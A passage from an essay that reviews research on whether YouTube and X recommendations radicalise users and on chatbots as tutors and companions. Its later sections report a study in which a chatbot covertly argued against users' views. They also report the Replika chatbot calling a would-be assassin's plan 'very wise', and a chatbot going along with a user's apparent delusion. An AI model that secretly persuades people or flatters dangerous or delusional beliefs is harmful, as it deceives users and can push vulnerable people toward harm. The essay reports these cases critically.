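Alfano and colleagues consider their prediction largely correct. They were right about the top and bottom of the list, but they had expected firearms to tie with gurus, and the share for gurus was about five times as high. The result for gurus stands out, while the order of the other topics means little because natural foods and firearms differ by about two videos in a hundred.

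Even that figure depends on a broad definition. A sober report on how food companies lobby regulators would seem to score a 2, since it claims that powerful forces influence its subject. The raters' agreement was .445 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Alfano designed the study and was one of the raters, so at least one rater knew the prediction. The paper also refers in passing to "the conspiracy theories of Jordan Peterson and Ben Shapiro", which suggests that the team had firm views about the gurus. This level of agreement is probably enough to distinguish .475 from .115, but not to rank the lower five topics.

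### A route that someone could take

The crawler's account had no viewing history, so YouTube could tailor its suggestions only to the searches and to an apparent location in St. Louis. Few people use YouTube without a viewing history. Alfano and colleagues defend the choice as a model of a completely passive viewer, but they note that ordinary people stop watching what they dislike.

The study also had no neutral baseline, so it showed that YouTube recommended conspiracy theories, but not that YouTube recommended more of them than another system would have. If nearly half of all popular videos about these gurus were conspiratorial, a system that picked among them at random would recommend conspiracy theories about as often as YouTube did.

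The study had no viewers, so it could not measure anyone's beliefs. Alfano and colleagues therefore claim only a *how-possibly* explanation, which shows how something could happen without showing that it does. They acknowledge that people who already lean toward conspiracy theories may be using YouTube to fill in the details. To rule that out, researchers would have to assign people at random to different videos and measure what they came to believe, which Alfano and colleagues thought would be hard to do ethically.

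One of their exploratory results suggests that the path to extreme material is less gradual than they had expected. They had thought viewers would reach it in stages, as when videos about jogging lead to videos about marathons and then ultramarathons. But when they checked the level at which each rated video had appeared, they found severe conspiracy theories from several topics only at the first level. At deeper levels, all the severe conspiracy theories came from one topic.

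The first level consists of search results. Someone who searched for one of these terms could have found a severe conspiracy theory before the recommender had suggested anything. Only videos that were among the most recommended were rated, so YouTube's recommendations did promote them, but a viewer did not need to go through milder videos to find them. The 2018 paper on seduction also covers search results, so its general theory still holds, but there is much less support for the claim that recommendations lead viewers to extreme content gradually.

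Alfano and colleagues think the "rabbit hole" is most pronounced for gurus, because guru videos make up almost all of the fifth level of recommendations. But this is true for every rating, including videos that contain no conspiracy theory. The crawler kept finding heavily recommended guru videos as it went deeper, but that doesn't mean the videos became more conspiratorial.

### What viewers choose and what YouTube suggests

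Haroon and colleagues (2022) point out in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* that an account with no history cannot set off the feedback loop that real users experience. Records of real viewing, however, mix the recommender's influence with the viewer's own choices. Haroon and colleagues therefore ran 100,000 automated accounts that first watched videos to build up a profile, and argued that YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme content. But Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) say in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* that the increase in extremity along a sequence of videos was small.

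Records of what people watch mostly suggest that viewers' own interests, more than recommendations, lead them to extreme videos. Long-running panels show no average rise in radical viewing over time or during a session, and people who watch such videos tend to read similar material elsewhere. Liu and colleagues also describe a study by Ribeiro and others, covering more than 330,000 videos, in which people who commented on milder right-wing channels often went on to comment on "alt-right" ones. This looks like the process Alfano had in mind, but it could equally be that these people's views were already changing.

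Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, found a way to pull the two influences apart. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people from a large American panel recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these, 93 had watched far-right news. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the person had really watched. The others ignored the person and followed a rule: take the top suggestion in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage. For each rule the researchers calculated

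preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the rule-following account's videos

A positive result means the person watched more partisan videos than YouTube would have served to someone who just followed its recommendations. The result was positive for all three rules. It was close to zero for people with centrist histories and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. Each far-right video among the first 60 added 0.002 or 0.003 to the result, so thirty would add 0.06 to 0.09, more than the starting value of 0.016 to 0.047.

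Unlike the hypothetical software with its algebra lessons and street fights, YouTube's suggestions led a far-right viewer who followed them back toward the political center. This counts against the view that recommender systems lead passive viewers to extreme beliefs.

The label "preference" is a little too strong, though. A person's viewing in 2022 partly reflects what YouTube had recommended in earlier years, and some of the person's 60 videos may have been recommendations too. The experiment compares choosing videos with following recommendations, but it can't show what these people would have wanted if YouTube had never recommended anything to them.

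Another test measured how long a user's old viewing habits affect YouTube's recommendations. When an account with a far-right history switched to moderate news, far-right videos essentially disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the earlier history was 30 or 120 videos long. They stayed on the homepage longer, especially after the 120-video history. If there is an attractor here, a viewer who wants to leave it can do so fairly quickly, at least since YouTube changed its system in 2019. Alfano's crawl took place that year, so his data may describe a system that was already being replaced.

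### Changing the recommendations at random

Liu and colleagues came closest to running the experiment that Alfano's group had considered so difficult. They built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real videos and real recommendations, and ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 participants. In three of the experiments, people watched a video on gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four suggestions, watching up to five videos in total. Some people got two suggestions on the same side as the last video and two on the other side, while the rest got three and one.

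The slanted suggestions changed what people watched. Among conservatives, the share of liberal videos fell by 12 percentage points, about what random clicking would produce. Opinions hardly moved, and most differences on a policy scale from 0 to 1 were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video, both in one minimum wage experiment. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so they would have detected a large immediate effect.

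The fourth experiment, in 2024, tested the rabbit hole idea directly. Participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The escalation had no detectable effect. Moderates' views did shift somewhat depending on which side the videos took, so the method could detect persuasion. Liu and colleagues also found that after an extreme video, YouTube's actual recommendations were slightly more moderate.

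These sessions lasted about 23 minutes on average, and the suggestions were not based on anyone's viewing history. The researchers avoided white nationalism and vaccine scepticism, the subjects that worry people most, for ethical reasons. They also point out that they could have missed a small group of very susceptible people. If recommendations radicalised one viewer in 10,000, a sample of 8,883 would probably include one such person or none, but there would be 200,000 among the two billion monthly users that Alfano and colleagues mention. The experiments are strong evidence against large-scale radicalisation, but they could not have detected an effect that rare.

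Until recently, longer experiments on other platforms had the same result. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, and political attitudes did not detectably change. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, substantially reduced how much people saw from politically like-minded sources. They did not find that such sources were polarizing users.

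In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) explain why those results may have been misleading. In the summer of 2023, they assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to either the ranked feed or the chronological one for seven weeks. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could study switching the algorithm on as well as off.

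Switching on the ranked feed moved users' opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while switching it off had no measurable effect. Users who switched it on were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats.

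The asymmetry probably arose because the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not. Someone who turns the algorithm off therefore still sees much of what it led them to. In the model of candour and friendship, the person likewise stayed candid after the friend had left. On X, though, part of what persists is outside the person, in the list of accounts they follow. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, which might explain some of the asymmetry.

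This is the best evidence so far that a real feed changes what people think, and it supports Alfano's general view of scaffolding better than his own crawl does. But it doesn't show radicalisation, because worrying more about immigration and inflation is ordinary in American politics, and the ranked feed had no detectable effect on party allegiance or on hostility to the other party. Ranking can still affect hostility in the moment. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users how individual posts made them feel. Posts chosen for engagement left people thinking worse of their political opponents than posts in chronological order did, but it is unclear whether that feeling lasts.

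These experiments may also miss the effect of recommender systems on what people post, because they only change which posts people see. Alfano and colleagues point out that video makers adjust their work to whatever the system rewards. If ranking by engagement makes everyone's videos angrier, that would affect people in both groups of an experiment, so the effect wouldn't show up as a difference between them.

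### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argues in secret

Unlike a list of videos, a chatbot can respond to a person's particular reasons. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an eight-week experiment with 3,160 people. Some participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and a third group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

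The most likely explanation for the gap is exposure. People seldom raise a given economic policy with a chatbot, so a chatbot covertly arguing for that policy has few chances to do so, whereas a feed's ranking determines which subjects people see. This may partly explain why seven weeks of X's ranked feed had an effect more than three times as large as eight weeks of covert argument, although the comparison is rough because the two experiments measured different opinions.

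The chatbot also worked against its users' opinions, whereas seduction in Alfano's sense begins with something the person accepts as their own thought. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a feed or chatbot that agrees with people and then takes them a step further. It is still a reason for caution about studies that make participants sit through a persuasive message, because in daily life people can change the subject.

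## How should recommender systems and chatbots be designed to support good thinking?

Alfano's 2018 and 2020 papers on online radicalisation both end with proposals for users, designers and governments. Neither paper tests its proposals, and both came out before the best experiments on recommendations. The case for most of the proposals does not depend on feeds turning people into extremists, because feeds can also waste someone's evening or narrow their inquiry.

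### Loosening the loop

When a search engine supplies both a question and its answer, it takes over reasoning that the user would otherwise do. Several of the remedies that Alfano and colleagues proposed in 2018 would return that reasoning to the user. After a few suggestions, the software would stop offering more until the user had gone through a "time out", so the user would have to think of the next question. It could also prompt people to reflect on their question or on the answer they have just received.

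Another remedy is to return more varied results after a few rounds. YouTube was already doing something similar in 2018 by showing sceptical material to people who searched for Islamic State content. The hypothetical software that squares a user's viewing ratio gives an idea of how much variety this takes. Let x be the favoured kind of video's share of viewing, and suppose a designer splits a fixed part m of every batch evenly between the two kinds. Then

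next x = (1 − m) · x² / (x² + (1 − x)²) + m/2

A little variety makes a user's viewing less extreme but doesn't stop it from drifting to one side. With m = 0.2, a user who starts at 60% drifts to about 89% and stays there. The two lopsided attractors disappear only when m reaches one half, and at that value or higher every user drifts toward an even split.

This kind of mixing weakens the pull of algebra lessons as much as that of street fights. Alfano and colleagues recognise this and reject any design rule against attractors in general. They suggest using software to flag attractors, for example by looking for a very high ratio of incoming to outgoing links. A team of computer scientists, social scientists and humanists would then decide whether the flagged material was hate speech or likely to radicalise people, and the company could rank it lower or remove it from search results.

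The ratio would be a crude detector on YouTube. Alfano's 2019 crawl followed five recommendations from each video, so the ratio there would only measure how often each video was recommended. Examining groups of videos would work better. Suppose 50 videos have 250 recommendations between them, and 240 of these lead to other videos in the group. Someone who clicks at random then has a 4% chance of leaving at each step and needs 25 steps on average to get out, even if no single video has an unusually high ratio.

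In 2020 Alfano and colleagues added a simpler proposal to turn autoplay off by default. It relies on most people's tendency to leave defaults alone, and anyone who wants another video can play it with one click. This is probably the safest of the proposals, because nobody has to decide which videos are bad.

### Whose aims count?

The 2018 paper takes its standard of good design from cognitive systems engineering, which treats the user and the software as a single interacting system and asks how well it serves the user's aims. Engineers have used this approach to design displays for surgeons and emergency technicians, whose aims are hardly in dispute. Alfano and colleagues think that the aims of news readers are also fairly clear: relevant and accurate news with as little friction as possible. (Their own time-outs would add friction, so they must think that some of it serves the reader.)

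In 2020 Alfano and colleagues called it "almost psychopathically greedy" to maximise the number of videos people finish without attending to the side effects, and said that YouTube should give up some profit to deal with them. A large trial in education supports the broader point that measures of engagement, such as watch time, do not always track benefit. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that, among 7,200 students over three semesters, AI tools that instructors designed for their own classes improved learning but did not change engagement, as measured by course activity records. Engagement data alone would not have shown that the tools helped.

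People who try to align AI systems with human values face the same difficulty, because engineers can only make a system maximise something they can measure, and that may not be what people care about. Alfano draws part of this link. He and his co-authors object to what companies optimise, propose the user's aims as a standard, and say that managing technological seduction will always require "humanistic reflection on the values we want our societies to embody". Neither paper applies this to AI systems in general, so that step is an inference.

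The user's aims cannot justify everything the papers propose. Ranking white nationalist videos lower may protect other people, but it does not help a committed white nationalist get what he wants. In 2018 Alfano and colleagues hoped to avoid imposing designers' values on users as far as feasible, yet their proposed review team would have to impose some. They acknowledge that their recommendations presuppose moral and political norms, and protecting third parties is a good reason for some of these recommendations.

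It is harder to judge a system that has already changed a user's aims. Suppose someone joins a video site to learn weightlifting and a year later mostly wants videos about a secret cabal, partly because of what the site recommended. If the test is whether the site serves the user's present aims, it passes, and any company could pass by changing users' aims to match its catalogue. Using the original aims is no better, because someone who came for weightlifting and grew to love physiology has changed too, and nobody should hold them to the aim they started with.

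One could ask instead whether the person would keep the new aim after learning how they came to have it and what the site had left out. This would separate many cases, though a believer in the cabal might dismiss the explanation as part of the plot. In their 2018 paper, Alfano and colleagues also suggest having a neutral third party survey potential users before designers finalise a website. They offer this as a way to strengthen design standards, but the survey would also record what people wanted before the system influenced them. On X, a survey taken after seven weeks of the ranked feed would have counted the activists people had newly followed as their own preference.

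### Vigilant users and large companies

The 2020 paper advises users to be vigilant and lists virtues that may help, including intellectual humility. This is surprising advice from Alfano, who had extended the situationist challenge to intellectual virtues. The paper cites research by Meyer in which people who scored higher on a humility scale that Alfano helped develop were less likely to accept fake news and conspiracy theories. This correlation does not show that telling people to be humbler makes them so, or that they would stay humble while watching autoplaying videos late at night. The 2018 paper gives another reason for doubt, quoting the philosopher Alessandra Tanesini's observation that the people furthest from intellectual virtue are the least likely to pay attention to good examples.

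Alfano and colleagues count changing one's settings as part of vigilance, so their view conflicts less with situationism than it seems to. A situationist could also recommend switching off autoplay, since it takes one good decision and reduces the need for self-control afterwards. But users still have to think of doing this, and Alfano and colleagues accept that individuals are not well placed to deal with a company as rich and powerful as Alphabet, YouTube's owner. They therefore ask more of companies and governments.

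The right government response depends on why a design is bad. In 2018 Alfano and colleagues expected careless but well-meaning companies to improve once they had guidance, and suggested a publicly funded collection of open-source algorithms for those that lack skill or money. Guidance is useless against reckless or malicious companies. For these, Alfano and colleagues suggested using the voluntary standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which governments could make compulsory, with penalties like those in the EU's data protection law.

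Such standards would need careful wording. Alfano and colleagues think Breitbart's "Black Crime" tag already violated ISO guidance on websites, particularly a provision about whether content is appropriate for the target group. But Breitbart could reply that its target group found the tag appropriate.

The 2020 paper adds that the law should make large companies support independent research with money, data and access to the people who build the algorithms. The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, now requires part of this. Very large platforms must explain the main parameters behind their recommendations, offer at least one option without profiling for each recommender system, and give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks. Detailed rules for requesting non-public data took effect in October 2025.

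The Act does not require platforms to make the version without profiling the default, and a platform could comply by ranking items by raw popularity. The experiment on X suggests another limit of a right to switch, because people who turned off the ranked feed still saw posts from the accounts it had led them to follow.

### A tutor who may be drunk

In *The use of large language models as scaffolds for proleptic reasoning*, Kudina, Ballsun-Stanton and Alfano (2025) propose that students use chatbots, which can answer back, to practise anticipating objections to an argument, stating them fairly and answering them. They borrow an image from Plato's *Meno*, in which true opinions run away unless a reason ties them down. Answering the likely objections in advance provides such a tie. Students often find it unkind to challenge a classmate, and Kudina and her co-authors hope that practice with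 software will make them more willing to do so.

The proposal reverses bottom-up seduction, since the chatbot poses a challenge that the student has to answer. The student also has to judge whether the challenge is any good. Ballsun-Stanton compares ChatGPT to a drunk tutor who is "always authoritative and usually correct". A sensible student checks its answers, because its tone is equally confident whether they are right or wrong.

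In one exchange from a unit on AI techniques at Macquarie University, a student who had been testing arguments on Claude 3.5 Sonnet pasted in a revised essay and asked for a harsh mark against the rubric. The student also asked whether the essay had dealt with the "political factors" in the question, and mentioned being tired, stressed and close to the deadline. Claude listed the essay's strengths and what could be stronger, and the student used the replies to improve the argument over several rounds. This was probably useful, but it is closer to getting feedback on a draft than to proleptic reasoning. Kudina and colleagues say the unit had no time to cover proleptic prompting.

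Kudina and colleagues asked chatbots to play devil's advocate against a philosophy paper, and needed three attempts and some editing of the prompt to get good results. Claude's response included the objection that the paper assumed, without argument, that people need temptation to develop "executive virtues" such as self-control. It also included the suggestion that repeatedly resisting temptation might drain willpower. Kudina and colleagues list this among Claude's best responses without mentioning that large replications have found little or no sign of such an effect. Students would learn something about psychology by checking the claim, but would otherwise confidently repeat a doubtful finding.

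OpenAI's o1 went further and suggested how to answer the objections. The software then supplies both the question and the answer, which is what Alfano had complained about with Google.

Kudina and colleagues claim that a chatbot's errors can help people learn, because finding out that an answer is wrong teaches something, just as confirming a right answer does. Students in Kudina's classes at TU Delft and Yale used chatbots to prepare for a debate on using AI to allocate social benefits, and they were able to catch many invented references because they already knew how academic references work. Kudina and colleagues argue that chatbots are most valuable to people who have already put in a lot of work, and that students should learn to write critical essays before using ChatGPT, much as children learn arithmetic before using calculators. In a colleague's critical thinking class, many low-effort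 assignments had the same structure and flaws because the students had given the free version of ChatGPT almost the same prompt.

All this rests on argument and classroom anecdote, and the paper does not compare a group that used the method with one that did not. Kudina and colleagues call Kudina's classroom examples "non-conclusive" and ask for a formal evaluation. Two trials have tested AI tutors in mathematics, but neither tested proleptic reasoning. In Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), teachers in Sierra Leone used a guided-learning chatbot in half of their weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks, and scores across 1,763 students rose by 0.26 standard deviations. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Bastani and colleagues, reports a field experiment at a Turkish high school. Students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse than students who had practised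 without one when both later took an exam with no chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of full answers largely avoided this harm.

### When the tutor sobers up

The claim about errors gets weaker as chatbots improve. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and a student checks 50 of the 100 at random. On average, the student misses 10 errors. Now suppose a better chatbot gets only 2 of 100 wrong, and the student, who rarely finds a mistake, checks only 5. The student now misses fewer than 2 errors on average and ends up with fewer false beliefs, but does a tenth as much checking. If checking was what taught critical thinking, the student learns less of it from the better chatbot.

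A chatbot doesn't have to be unreliable to give people practice in answering objections. Kudina and colleagues expected chatbots to produce mainly common objections, because the models predict likely words. They thought this suited John Stuart and Harriet Taylor Mill's advice that people should be able to answer at least the common ones. The strongest models can now also find uncommon objections, which helps students who can answer them. But a beginner may be unable to answer them and may give up a true belief because the chatbot argued well. This is a real risk, given how much a single openly persuasive conversation changed people's views in the stealth persuasion experiment.

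The proposal therefore works best when students write their own answer before they see the chatbot's. Kudina and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that students attach an annotated log of the conversation to their assignment.

### A chatbot that agrees

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. Osler's *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) examines the weeks he had spent talking to Sarai, a companion chatbot made by Replika. When he said he was an assassin, Sarai replied that it was impressed, and it called his plan "very wise". A mental health assessment later found that he had psychosis.

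Osler argues that the delusion was distributed across Chail and the chatbot, Sarai. He used Sarai as a tool to store and develop his plan, but it was also a companion whose agreement made a private fantasy feel like a shared reality. Osler suggests that this may have helped turn belief into action, but acknowledges that the suggestion is speculative. We cannot tell from one case what Chail would have done without the chatbot. Osler also thinks that much of the worry remains for people who reject the theory of distributed cognition. That seems right, since a chatbot can strengthen a delusion without being part of anyone's mind.

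Chail's case reverses the first step of technological seduction, because he told the software what he thought and it agreed. A chatbot can also argue with its user, as the Macquarie students found, but they had asked for criticism. Relying on users to ask is a serious weakness in the proleptic proposal, because the people who most need to hear objections are probably the least likely to request them.

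Companies could make chatbots less flattering and have them check facts, but Osler doubts that this would be enough. A chatbot depends on what people tell it about their own lives. In Osler's example, a user asks Claude how to retrieve a huge inheritance that their mother is hiding in a Swiss vault, and Claude accepts the story and offers advice about Swiss law. No database could settle whether the money exists, but a chatbot can still ask what makes the user think so, or how the mother would describe the situation. These proleptic questions might help when facts can't be checked, although someone with a delusion may have an answer ready.

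Andy Clark, who devised the example of Otto's notebook with David Chalmers, puts more weight on habits. In *Extending minds with generative AI* (2025), he calls for "extended cognitive hygiene". Adhikari (2026), in *Doom Researching*, explains this as critical practices that keep outside aids contributing to a person's thinking instead of degrading it. According to New Scientist, Clark considers handing mental work to outside aids neither good nor bad in itself, but he worries about what happens if online services become unavailable. Like advice to be vigilant, his advice depends on people remembering to follow it.

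Adhikari would build some of these habits into the software. After several questions, the chatbot would ask the user to write a paragraph, or to say what they now believe and on what evidence. It could also hide an answer and ask the user to recall it. In Adhikari's model, fluent and reassuring answers make people think they know more, but their knowledge grows only through their own synthesis and recall, so a long session can widen the gap between what they think they know and what they do know. Adhikari has no data to test the model. The prompts would serve much the same purpose as the pauses and reflection that Alfano, Carter and Cheong proposed for search engines in 2018.

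Companies have little reason to add prompts that ask for evidence. Osler thinks they are very unlikely to discourage intimate conversations, because these build trust and make people use chatbots more. A company whose chatbot kept asking for evidence might lose users to a rival whose chatbot simply agreed with them. This is one argument for making such prompts part of a binding standard.
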